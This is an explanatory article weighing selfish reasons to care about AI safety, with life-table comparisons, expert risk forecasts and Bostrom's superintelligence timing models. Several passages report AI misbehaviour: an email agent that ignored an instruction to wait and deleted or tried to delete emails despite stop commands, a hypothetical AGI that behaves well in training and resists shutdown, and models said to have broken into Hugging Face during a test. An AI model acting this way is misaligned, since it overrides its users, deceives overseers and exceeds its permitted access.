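# Self-interested reasons to care about AI safety

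## What is a self-interested reason to care about AI safety?

AI safety is the work of preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system acts against what people intend. A self-interested reason to care about it is based on what a person would lose if AI went badly, such as their life, health, savings or job. Much of the writing in favour of AI safety is based on concern for others, including strangers, whole societies and future generations.

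AI could harm a person in ways that range from minor inconvenience to death. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts advised on, covers the risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. Some of these risks have already caused documented harm, while others are uncertain but could be severe. According to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026), the risks in the report include malfunctions, malicious use, and effects on jobs and human autonomy.

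### Alignment, AGI and superintelligence

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making a system do what its developers and users intend. A small incident in February 2026 showed a system failing to do this. Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, had connected an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) to her email. She had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so big that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses earlier text to make room for more, which dropped the instruction to wait. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent to stop it.

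*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the agent deleted Yue's whole inbox, whereas *Incident 1542* (AI Incident Database, 2026) records only that it tried to delete emails despite repeated commands to stop. Both rely on Yue's own account. Nobody had attacked the agent or asked it to do harm.

Systems can also go wrong earlier, in training. Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to win a video game by reaching a coin at the right-hand end of the stage. When the researchers moved the coin, the model still navigated well, but it headed for the far right instead of the coin. Training had rewarded going right and going to the coin equally, and the model had learned to go right.

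How much such errors matter depends on what the system can do. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people, and a superintelligence is far more capable than the best people in nearly every field. Yue could switch her agent off, but Shulman and Thornley worry that a powerful AGI with the wrong goal might not allow this. Being switched off would get in the way of its goal, so it would have reason to behave well in training and resist later. They fear this could lead to an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI kills all or most people alive.

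### Whose interests count

A person's self-interest is whatever makes their own life go better, apart from any concern for strangers. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) describes three families of theory: a life goes better when the person's desires are satisfied, when it contains certain things that are good whether or not the person wants them, such as knowledge, or through some mixture of the two. The disagreement hardly matters for most of what AI puts at risk, because a person who is dead or destitute does badly on almost any of these theories.

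If every desire counted towards self-interest, every deliberate act would be self-interested, and a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades would be as selfish as one who pushes a comrade onto it. To avoid that result, desire theorists usually count only self-regarding desires, such as a wish for one's own pleasure, and exclude wishes for other people's welfare. On this strict reading, a father's self-interest in his daughter's survival covers his own grief and the loss of her company, but not what she would lose.

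Few people think about their children that way. In his 1942 essay *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines*, the philosopher C. D. Broad coined the term "self-referential altruism" for what he took to be the common-sense view. On this view, we have some obligation to everyone, but its urgency depends on how the other person is related to us. It is most urgent towards parents, children, people we love and who love us, and those who have made sacrifices for us, and least urgent towards those who are merely fellow sentient beings. For Broad, your daughter's claim is more urgent than a stranger's in the sense that it is right to secure a certain minimum for her before you begin to consider the stranger. Her claim is more urgent the higher that minimum is.

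Broad was describing duties, which can conflict with prudence. A parent who dies to save a child may do something most people would admire while making their own life go worse. Still, when people ask what AI means "for me", they are usually thinking of their household. It is therefore best to work out a person's stake on the strict reading first, then see how much it grows when the family's own losses count as well. A reason that holds only on the wider reading is still personal, though not purely selfish.

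### Why some writers object to the word "longtermist"

Arguments over AI safety often involve the person-affecting view, which holds that an effect matters only if it falls on people who already exist or who will exist whatever we do. On this view, human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed, but the absence of later generations would not make it worse.

Longtermism is the view that the most important effects of our actions today are those on the far future. Many longtermists therefore fear extinction mainly because it would prevent an enormous number of future lives.

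People often call AI safety a longtermist cause because longtermists did much to promote it. In *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* ("x-risk" means existential risk), the pseudonymous writer AISafetyIsNotLongtermist (2022) objected that this label gets newcomers stuck in arguments about whether future people matter, when the case for AI safety does not need that premise. They also thought it made the danger sound remote, when they expected AGI within their own lifetime.

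Vaughn Papenhausen, a commenter on the post, pointed out that calling AI safety a "longtermist cause" can mean either that longtermists have strong reasons to care about it or that nobody else does. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and the post argues against the second. Shulman and Thornley also argue against the second, using ordinary government accounting. They estimate that if the United States prevented a global catastrophe in 2035, about 80% of the American life-years saved would belong to Americans already alive in 2025. They conclude that "even entirely self-interested Americans have reason to hope" for more government effort against catastrophes.

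A self-interested person can hope that a government will act, since hoping takes no effort. But AISafetyIsNotLongtermist concedes that the danger probably does not justify working on AI safety "from a purely selfish perspective", because one person's effect is tiny.

### Having a stake, worrying and acting

That concession depends on the difference between having a personal stake and having a reason to act, which the phrase "reason to care" tends to blur. A personal stake is what a person would lose or gain depending on how AI turns out, whether or not they can affect it. Passengers on an aeroplane in a storm have an enormous stake in the pilot's skill, and they may be right to worry if there is good evidence of danger. But they can do nothing useful beyond fastening a seat belt, and worrying makes the flight worse. A person has a self-interested reason to act only if acting would change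 what they stand to lose or gain by enough to make it worthwhile for them.

So for each thing a person might lose to AI, there are three tests:

1. Is the loss likely and large?
2. Would safer AI, and not some other remedy, reduce it?
3. Can this person change the outcome, or their own exposure to it, by enough to repay the cost?

Yue's case does poorly on the first two. Losing one's email is a nuisance, perhaps a serious one, but not a disaster. An agent that reliably followed its instructions would have prevented the loss, but a backup would have undone most of it, and anyone can make a backup without waiting for better AI. On the third, she could easily have kept the agent out of her real inbox. Her case is a good self-interested reason to be careful with agents, but a weak reason to support alignment research.

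An AI catastrophe is the opposite case. The loss could hardly be larger, though its likelihood is disputed, and no backup exists. Safer AI is the obvious remedy, but one ordinary person has no obvious way to affect the outcome. Much confusion about selfish reasons comes from assuming that a high score on the first test settles the third.

### Putting a number on it

The third test is a piece of arithmetic:

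**personal gain = (fall in probability caused by the act) × (loss avoided) − cost**

Suppose a $30 smoke alarm halves the chance that a person living alone will die in a house fire over the alarm's lifetime, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. That reduces the probability of death by 1 in 20,000, or 0.00005. If we value avoiding death at $10 million, the alarm is worth 0.00005 × $10 million = $500, a gain of $470 after subtracting its price.

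The formula multiplies the loss by the fall in probability, not by the probability itself. Suppose a faulty alarm cuts the same risk by only 1%. The danger of fire is as great as before, but the alarm is now worth $10, so buying it for $30 would be a mistake. An alarm is worth $30 only if it lowers the probability by at least 3 in a million.

Counting the family also changes the answer. If four people live in the house, each facing the same risk, and the buyer values the other three lives as highly as their own, the working alarm is worth $2,000 to the buyer, while its price stays the same.

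For other stakes, the loss avoided might be a year's wages or part of a pension. Multiplying the loss by the reduction in its probability can then understate the gain, because losing everything usually hurts a person more than ten times as much as losing a tenth. That is why people sensibly buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

### Where the $10 million comes from

The $10 million figure is the value of a statistical life, the money value that governments place on preventing one expected death. It comes from small risks spread over many people rather than from pricing any one person's life. If 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year, removing that risk prevents one death on average, though nobody can say whose. If each person would pay $1,000 to remove the risk, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death.

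Shulman and Thornley explain that economists estimate what people would pay for safety by asking them or by observing their choices. Those choices include how much people spend on bicycle helmets, airbags and smoke alarms, and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work such as servicing nuclear reactors. American agencies rely mainly on wage data and European agencies on surveys. Both methods have weaknesses, since people answer hypothetical questions loosely, and wages are a poor measure of the value of safety when workers don't know how dangerous their jobs are. The U.S. Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range from about $7 million to $16.5 million, so $10 million is a round number well within that range.

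The $10 million figure is an average over a population. It does not mean that a person would accept $10 million to die for certain, and it does not measure earnings or how much somebody matters. An individual may reasonably use another number. For example, someone who would pay only $200 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, perhaps because money is tight, implicitly values a statistical life at $2 million. For that person the smoke alarm is worth $100, which is still more than $30.

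The method is also least trustworthy for large risks, because what people pay to avoid tiny risks is a poor guide to what they would, or could, pay to avoid large ones. If a life is valued at $10 million, cutting one's chance of death by 5 percentage points is worth $500,000, more than many people could raise by selling everything they own.

Shulman and Thornley's figures show that safety spending can be a good bargain for a country but a very bad one for a citizen who pays alone. They estimate that a decade-long package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters would cost less than $400 billion and, on deliberately cautious assumptions, bring Americans at least $646 billion in benefits. Divided among 330 million people, that is roughly $1,200 of cost and $1,960 of benefit each, so a selfish citizen should be glad to see everyone pay. But if only one citizen pays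 $1,200, and each dollar buys an equal share of the protection, the reduction in that citizen's own risk is worth less than a thousandth of a cent. The same citizen would do better to let others pay, which economists call free riding, and spend $30 of the money on a smoke alarm.

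## How likely is AI to kill me, compared with other causes of death?

Any estimate of the chance of dying in an AI catastrophe is a guess, because none has happened. The chance of dying from everything else comes from life tables, which record what fraction of people die at each age. Comparing the two is awkward, but it is the obvious way to judge whether death by AI is likely enough to deserve an ordinary person's attention.

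### The 2022 calculation

The post *My Most Likely Reason to Die Young is AI X-Risk* takes its title from a comparison of this kind. Its author, AISafetyIsNotLongtermist, was a 23-year-old man living in the United Kingdom. He worked out his chance of dying within 30 years as follows:

1. For each year, he took the probability that AGI would arrive, from a forecast by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra.
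2. He multiplied each of these by 7.9%, the probability that AGI would lead to an existential catastrophe, from a report by Joseph Carlsmith.
3. He added up the results to 2052, which gave a 3.7% chance of death from AI.
4. He added up the chances of death in a UK life table over the same years, which gave 5.3% for all other causes.

AI made up 3.7 of the 9 percentage points, or 41%. If he died before his mid-fifties, AI would be the most likely single cause, because he estimated that no ordinary cause accounts for more than a quarter of other deaths.

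His inputs are now out of date. Dividing 3.7% by 7.9% shows that Cotra's forecast gave AGI slightly less than an even chance of arriving by 2052, and many researchers now expect it sooner. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the change using surveys by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. In 2022, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. By December 2024, that date had moved up to 2042. Carlsmith also more than doubled his estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2070 after writing his report. The post's author already thought both inputs were too low, and his own rough guesses were a 25% risk given AGI and an even chance of AGI by 2040.

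Other flaws made the result too high. Carlsmith's 7.9% includes outcomes in which people permanently lose control of their future but survive, so it is not strictly a probability of death. The author also admitted that almost everyone who had seriously analysed these questions was already worried about AI.

He had also left out other disasters. One reader added nuclear war to the spreadsheet, assuming a 0.39% yearly chance of an exchange between the United States and Russia and a 50% chance that a Briton would die in it. Over 30 years, the estimated risk of dying in a nuclear war was slightly higher than the risk from all natural causes combined. The author accepted the point but cautioned that men in their twenties and thirties rarely die, so almost any catastrophe with a guessed probability of a few per cent looks enormous beside their ordinary risks.

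### Deaths or years of life?

A commenter called nostalgebraist found a mistake in the spreadsheet's arithmetic. A person can be killed by AI in 2045 only if they are still alive then. The spreadsheet accounted for this in ordinary deaths but not in deaths from AI, so it counted some people as dying twice. The correction is small for a 23-year-old, because nearly everyone that age survives the next few decades, but it would be large for a 70-year-old.

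Nostalgebraist's other, more serious objection was that the calculation stops in 2052. The fact that a bus is more likely than Alzheimer's disease to kill someone young is no reason to worry more about buses than about Alzheimer's. That cutoff would suit someone who valued every year of life equally until 2052 and placed no value on life afterwards, and hardly anyone has such preferences.

AISafetyIsNotLongtermist mostly agreed, but replied that age at death matters. A person who avoids Alzheimer's will soon die of something else, whereas a young person who steps out of the way of a bus probably has another 60 years. He had not done the calculation, but he expected AI to reduce a young person's life expectancy noticeably. The number of years of life a person can expect to lose is therefore a better measure.

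Another way to avoid the problem is to follow a person through their whole life. Someone born in 2001 and living in the United States did this anonymously in 2023, by simulating many possible futures. The model used American death rates until AGI arrived, with a median date of 2034 taken from the forecasting website Metaculus. After that, the person either died from AGI or survived it, and survivors had an 80% chance that AGI would eventually solve ageing. The results were:

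- a 10% chance of dying before AGI;
- a 35% chance of dying from it;
- a 12% chance of surviving AGI but dying of something else, in most cases because nobody ever solved ageing;
- a 43% chance of living to see ageing solved.

The simulation's inputs are one person's guesses, so its results are no more reliable than those guesses. The author described the survival odds as pessimistic and chose the 80% "without much thinking about it". When the author moved the median date of AGI to 2056 and used a risk that started at 15% and fell to 1% by 2060, the chance of dying from AI dropped to between 1% and 4% for most people.

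### The comparison at 25, 45 and 70

A simpler approach is to work out what different levels of AI risk would mean, without choosing one. The table below does this for British men over the next 20 years, using rounded death rates close to those in recent official life tables. At 25, about 0.8% of men die within ten years and 2.5% within 20. At 45 the figures are 3.4% and 11%, and at 70 they are 27% and 73%.

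Suppose that if an AI catastrophe happens, it happens in exactly ten years and kills everyone. The three men would then be 35, 55 and 80, and without the catastrophe they could expect to live about 45, 27 and 8.5 more years.

| Age now | Chance of dying within 20 years without AI | If AI risk is 1% | If AI risk is 5% | If AI risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5% | 29% of deaths; 5 months lost | 67% of deaths; 2.2 years lost | 81% of deaths; 4.5 years lost |
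| 45 | 11% | 8% of deaths; 3 months lost | 31% of deaths; 1.3 years lost | 49% of deaths; 2.6 years lost |
| 70 | 73% | 1% of deaths; 3 weeks lost | 5% of deaths; 4 months lost | 10% of deaths; 7 months lost |

The 25-year-old with a 5% AI risk is an example of how the entries are calculated. He has a 99.2% chance of reaching 35, so his chance of dying in the catastrophe is 5% × 99.2%, or just under 5%. His chance of dying from something else is 0.8% before the catastrophe, plus 95% of the remaining 1.7%, which comes to 2.4%. AI therefore accounts for about two-thirds of his chance of dying. He would lose 45 years if AI killed him, so his expected loss is just under 5% of 45 years, or 2.2 years.

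The 2.2-year loss is an average across all such men. About one in 20 would lose 45 years, and the rest would lose nothing to AI.

The table supports nostalgebraist's complaint about shares. AI accounts for about 30% of deaths both for a 25-year-old man facing a 1% risk and for a 45-year-old man facing a 5% risk, yet the older man stands to lose three times as much life. At any level of risk, the 25-year-old stands to lose about seven times as many years as the 70-year-old. Women have a lower ordinary risk of death at each of these ages, so AI would account for a larger share of their deaths.

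If AI also made much longer lives possible, a person who died in a catastrophe would lose more years than the table shows, because the table counts only the years that people can expect to live now.

### What researchers and forecasters estimate

Which column applies depends on whose estimate one accepts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the main question from the 2023 round of Grace's survey, which asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. In the newest round, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, the median was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, Portfolio reports. That round was published in September 2026, but the researchers answered it in December 2024. The question set no deadline and counted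 a permanent loss of power as well as death, so the answers are only weak evidence about the chance of being killed by AI in any particular 20 years.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has asked a question closer to what a selfish person wants to know. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it surveyed AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. According to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of that period. It also asked for answers assuming either slow AI progress up to 2030, leaving AI as a capable assistant, or rapid progress, with AI matching or surpassing the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The overall medians below come from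 Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, the Greek version of a Bloomberg column.

| Median estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, overall | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, overall | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

These are the chances that a catastrophe happens, and most people could survive one of this size. The median expert's 2% by 2050 would give each person a 0.2% chance of dying in the catastrophe if it killed a tenth of humanity at random, and a 2% chance if it killed everyone. Most of that range is below even the lowest column of the life-table comparison. If progress is rapid, the range rises to between 0.5% and 5%.

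The gap between experts and superforecasters used to be wider. From June to October 2022, the institute ran a tournament in which both groups forecast threats to humanity, including nuclear war, disease and AI. According to Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.1% and 0.38%. Since then, the experts' figure for catastrophe has fallen to 5%, while the superforecasters' has barely moved. The 2026 panel is a different group of people, so the drop doesn't show that any expert changed their mind.

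The 2022 participants also disagreed about dangers in general. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert saw a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any source by 2100, while the median superforecaster saw a 9% chance. Some of the disagreement about AI may therefore reflect how likely each group thinks catastrophe is from any cause.

Individual researchers have given much higher figures, often for much shorter periods. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He also said "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts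 Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation, has published interviews with 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade approached people through its own contacts and that those who agreed mainly had something to say, so the interviews show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not how many.

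### How far to trust the numbers

Small changes in wording can shift these forecasts by decades. In December 2024, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked instead when it would be possible to automate every occupation, they gave 2098. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be 56 years after the first, and the researchers who ran the survey cannot fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar gap of more than 69 years in the survey's 2023 round.

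Answers about extinction have varied less. In 2023, AI Impacts asked different researchers slightly different versions of the question, including one limited to the next hundred years, and the median for every version was 5% or 10%. But 5% and 10% are in separate columns of the life-table comparison, so a person using it will get a different result depending on which median they choose.

Researchers' estimates also vary widely around the median. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, points out that in the newest round a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. He argues that outsiders can usually trust an expert consensus, but that none exists here. On that evidence, a layperson can find as much support among researchers for an estimate of 1% as for one of 25%.

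Survey results also depend on who answers. When organisers asked the audience of a public event about AI risk at Harvard University almost the same question, the median answer was between 40% and 60%. People who go to such an event are probably more worried than most. The AI Impacts survey could have a milder form of the same bias, since only about 10% of the researchers contacted in 2024 replied.

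Grace defends the survey method in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, using the 2023 round. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. About 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. The strongest evidence is that researchers who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%. The result is therefore unlikely to come only from people who were already worried about AI. This does not show that the estimate is accurate, because people who have barely thought about a question may not answer it well.

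The sample may also leave out some of the best-informed people, because researchers at the leading AI companies publish less than they used to at the conferences from which AI Impacts drew its list. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This is consistent with a median of 10%, since people can think something has a 10% chance of happening and still worry more about other things.

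Some respondents may say 5% when they mean "very unlikely", and would have said 0.01% if they were used to thinking in probabilities. The superforecasters are a partial check on this, because they regularly work with small probabilities. They gave lower figures than the experts, but their estimate of 0.88% by 2050 is still far above 0.01%.

Nobody has a track record on this kind of question. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on political and economic questions that were settled within a few years, and there is little evidence that their skill extends to forecasts about new technology or the end of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute checks its panel's shorter-range forecasts as the results come in, but a forecaster who gives a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2100 cannot learn from the outcome in time to improve.

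Agreement between AI systems doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 language models gave a median answer of 10.0% to the AI Impacts question, with nine-tenths of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. Language models learn from human writing, which includes much discussion of these estimates, so their agreement mostly reflects that discussion rather than 241 independent opinions.

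All these figures can also go out of date quickly. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel answered before OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that its models had broken into another company, Hugging Face, during a test. In December 2024, 34% of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey preferred slower AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced systems. The surveys may differ in their samples and questions, so the change could be smaller than it looks.

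Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable, and that people should treat them as rough estimates. They give a person reason not to be confident that AI won't kill them, but are too unreliable to show whether the risk is 0.5% or 5%.

### The sceptics' case, and why 1% is a lot

A sceptic can estimate the risk from how long species have lasted in the past instead of from opinion surveys. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, which suggests a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction in any decade. Humans live all over the world and have no rival species, so a sceptic might put the chance for humans far lower, perhaps at 1 in 10 million. On this view, people who give higher numbers have the burden of proof. To change the sceptic's mind, they would need something like an AI disaster that killed a million people, or a model of the danger built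 on real data.

The fossil record is a fair reason to distrust a figure such as 50%, but a weaker reason to accept 1 in 10 million, because it covers only dangers that mammals have already met, and no mammal has lived alongside machines smarter than itself.

Sceptics also doubt that AI could kill everyone even if it tried, because the logistics would be very difficult and millions of people live in remote places that would be hard to reach. This is important to someone worried about the survival of the species, but less comforting to a selfish person in a large city, who could die in a catastrophe that a few million people elsewhere survived.

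Other objections apply to smaller catastrophes too. Some of the Forecasting Research Institute's participants expected early disasters to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. One participant, quoted by Insider.gr, thought deaths on that scale would most plausibly result from human decisions, with AI in a supporting role. If so, part of the danger comes from war or terrorism, and making AI follow its users' instructions more faithfully would not remove that part.

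The usual reply to the sceptics is that even a small probability of being killed by AI is large compared with everyday risks. A 1% risk over 20 years, spread evenly, is about 0.05% a year. A British man of 25 has roughly a 0.06% chance of dying in a given year from all other causes, so the AI risk would nearly double his chance of death. It would raise a 45-year-old man's chance by about a fifth. Insider.gr cites Molly Kinder, a researcher on AI and jobs, who says people regularly go to great lengths to avoid dangers much less likely and less harmful than this one.

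The reply works only for someone who thinks the risk is near 1%. A person who thinks it is 1 in 10 million can ignore it as they ignore meteorites. Most of the forecasts fall between these two figures. If we take the superforecasters' estimate of a 0.88% chance of catastrophe by 2050, and assume that the catastrophe kills only a tenth of humanity, each person's risk is about 1 in 1,100. That is small, but about nine times the 1-in-10,000 risk that made a $30 smoke alarm worth buying.

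A low forecast may also depend on precautions that nobody has taken yet. One of Hanania's readers pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous systems. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gives a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. A forecaster who says 1% because they expect the world to act in time would give a higher number if they expected it to do nothing.

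## Would a selfish person want advanced AI sooner, even if it were less safe?

Advanced AI might kill a selfish person, but it might also cure whatever would otherwise kill them. They therefore have to weigh the danger of an unsafe system against the danger of dying before a safe one arrives. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that is fatal without treatment. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because declining to play roulette keeps a person safe, while forgoing superintelligence would leave people exposed to the causes that already kill about 170,000 every day.

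In his working paper, he takes the person-affecting view and asks what would be best for everyone alive now as a group, but the same calculation applies to one person.

### Where the 97% comes from

The simplest model in the paper compares launching superintelligence today with never launching it. If nobody ever launches it, the average person alive has about 40 years left, which is the world's life expectancy at birth (roughly 73) minus the median age (a little over 30).

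If the launch succeeds, Bostrom assumes that medicine will keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of healthy people that age die each year, and a person who faced the same risk every year could expect to live 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

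This holds for any x below about 97%. At 97%, a person has a 3% chance of 1,400 years, an average of 42 years, which is slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have had.

Replying to a critic, Bostrom wrote that it could be highly misleading to say that a 97% risk would be acceptable, because the model shows only which choice gives the longer life expectancy. It leaves out who gains and who loses, and it counts the thousandth extra year as much as the first. The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

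The critic pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone gives each person the same odds as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the second plan monstrous. Bostrom replied that killing people on purpose may be morally different from letting a technology go ahead, and that some people object to unequal results even when everyone had an equal chance. But a purely selfish person who doesn't know which group they would be in has no reason to prefer either plan. The objection shows that selfishness would be a bad guide to public policy, but it doesn't refute the arithmetic.

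Another weakness of the surgery comparison is that a patient can refuse an operation, but nobody can opt out of a superintelligence that a company or government launches. Some selfish people would refuse if they could, because they value the life they already have.

### How long to wait

The choice is rarely between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying in the meantime. In Bostrom's timing model, everyone has a 2.5% chance of dying each year before the launch, which corresponds to 40 years of remaining life. The risk from launching falls by a fixed proportion each year. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when that risk has fallen to

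**(m₀ − m₁) ÷ (m₀ + r)**

Here m₀ is the yearly chance of dying before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the yearly chance afterwards (0.0007), and r is the rate at which AI risk falls. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. The table gives the best wait for several starting points.

| AI risk if launched today | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 5% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
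|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 7 months |
| 20% | launch now | launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | launch now | 8.8 years | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 18 years | 14 years | 4.6 years |
| Highest risk at which to launch | 69% | 32% | 19% | 3% |

The percentages across the top are proportions of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall reduces a 20% risk to 18%. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls at a moderate speed. If it halves every year, researchers soon finish most of the work, and if it hardly falls, waiting achieves little.

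In the bottom row, where the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the model's best plan is to launch when there is still a 32% chance of killing everyone. Waiting another 30 years would reduce that to about 7%, but more than half of the people alive at the planned launch would die in the meantime.

One reader worried that people who followed this model would keep postponing the launch, because each year's population would again find it best to wait. This doesn't happen in the simple model, since the target level of risk stays the same whenever people do the calculation. But Bostrom thinks real decision-makers might procrastinate, particularly if the people in charge are always healthy and not very old.

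### Impatience and a better life

These results assume that a year of life in the distant future is worth as much as next year, but most people value the nearer year more. Economists represent this preference with a discount rate, which reduces the value of a benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 3% a year, 40 years of expected life are worth about 18 years at full value, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. The limit in the go/no-go model then falls from 97% to 44%.

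Discounting can also lengthen the best wait. For a risk that starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, a 3% discount rate raises it from about 9 years to about 15. But if life after a successful launch is also twice as good as life now, the best wait falls to about 6 years, because an impatient person dislikes waiting for a better life. Bostrom finds that when the improvement is large enough, a higher discount rate makes the best launch date earlier.

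He also accounts for the possibility that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. But the adjustment he uses, taken from health economics, is mild. On its own, it implies that a person would accept a 40% chance of immediate death in return for a doubled lifespan. Anyone who finds that reckless should want a longer wait than his models give.

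### "Swift to harbor, slow to berth"

Nobody can launch a superintelligence yet, so Bostrom's more detailed models separate the years before AGI is ready from any pause between then and its full release. He expects safety research to go fastest at the start of the pause, when researchers could study the real system instead of weaker ones and use it to help with the work. He imagines weeks or months of very rapid progress, then about a year of fast progress, then a slowdown as the easier problems run out.

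A pause is therefore worth most just after AGI becomes available. In many of his scenarios the best pause lasts from a few months to a few years, and in some it is also best to speed up the work before AGI. He sums up this plan as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The system should launch sooner if it keeps passing safety tests and later if it keeps failing them. However, the tests in his model can expose a terrible system but cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk.

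The plan to hurry towards AGI and then pause works only if somebody can stop at the end. Bostrom likes the idea of a leading company using its lead to take extra precautions, but he says any current lead is only a few months. He also says a pause could backfire by coming too early, pushing the work towards less careful countries, or turning into a permanent ban. If a late pause proves impossible, hurrying loses much of its appeal, because people would reach the dangerous stage sooner without the safety research that was supposed to justify the hurry.

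### Why the old and the young disagree

Under the 1,400-year assumption, age makes almost no difference to the go/no-go answer. Someone with 50 years left gains from a launch at any risk below 96%, and someone with 9 years left at any risk below 99%. But Bostrom also considers a more modest AI that adds only 20 years to people's lives. A launch then raises life expectancy if

**x < 20 ÷ (years left + 20)**

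The limit is 29% for a person with 50 years left, such as a British man of about 30, and 69% for a person with 9 years left, such as a man of about 80. The older man has less to lose, so he can accept more than twice the risk for the same 20 years.

Timing divides them further. Suppose a person wants only to be alive after the launch, whenever it comes. They must live until the launch and then survive it, so their chance of success is

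**chance of living until the launch × (1 − p)**

where p is the AI risk at that moment. Let m be the person's chance of dying from other causes in the coming year. Waiting that year reduces their chance of success by about m × (1 − p), as a share of their chance of being alive now, and the fall in p adds to it. They should therefore keep waiting as long as

**yearly fall in p > m × (1 − p)**

If the AI risk is 10%, a man of about 40 with a 0.15% yearly chance of dying should wait if another year would cut the AI risk by more than 0.135 percentage points. A man in his late seventies, with a 5% yearly chance of dying, should wait only if it would cut the risk by more than 4.5 points, which very few safety programmes could be relied on to do.

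This rule gives young people much longer waits than the table above, which assigns everyone the same 2.5% yearly chance of dying. Suppose the AI risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The best wait in the table is eight months, but a 25-year-old British man with ordinary death rates who followed the rule would wait about 20 years. By then the AI risk would be about 2.5%, and another year would reduce it by only a quarter of a point, roughly his chance of dying in that year. An 80-year-old would want to launch at once, because the first year of waiting would reduce the risk by 2 points, and he would need a reduction of more than 4 points to make the wait worthwhile.

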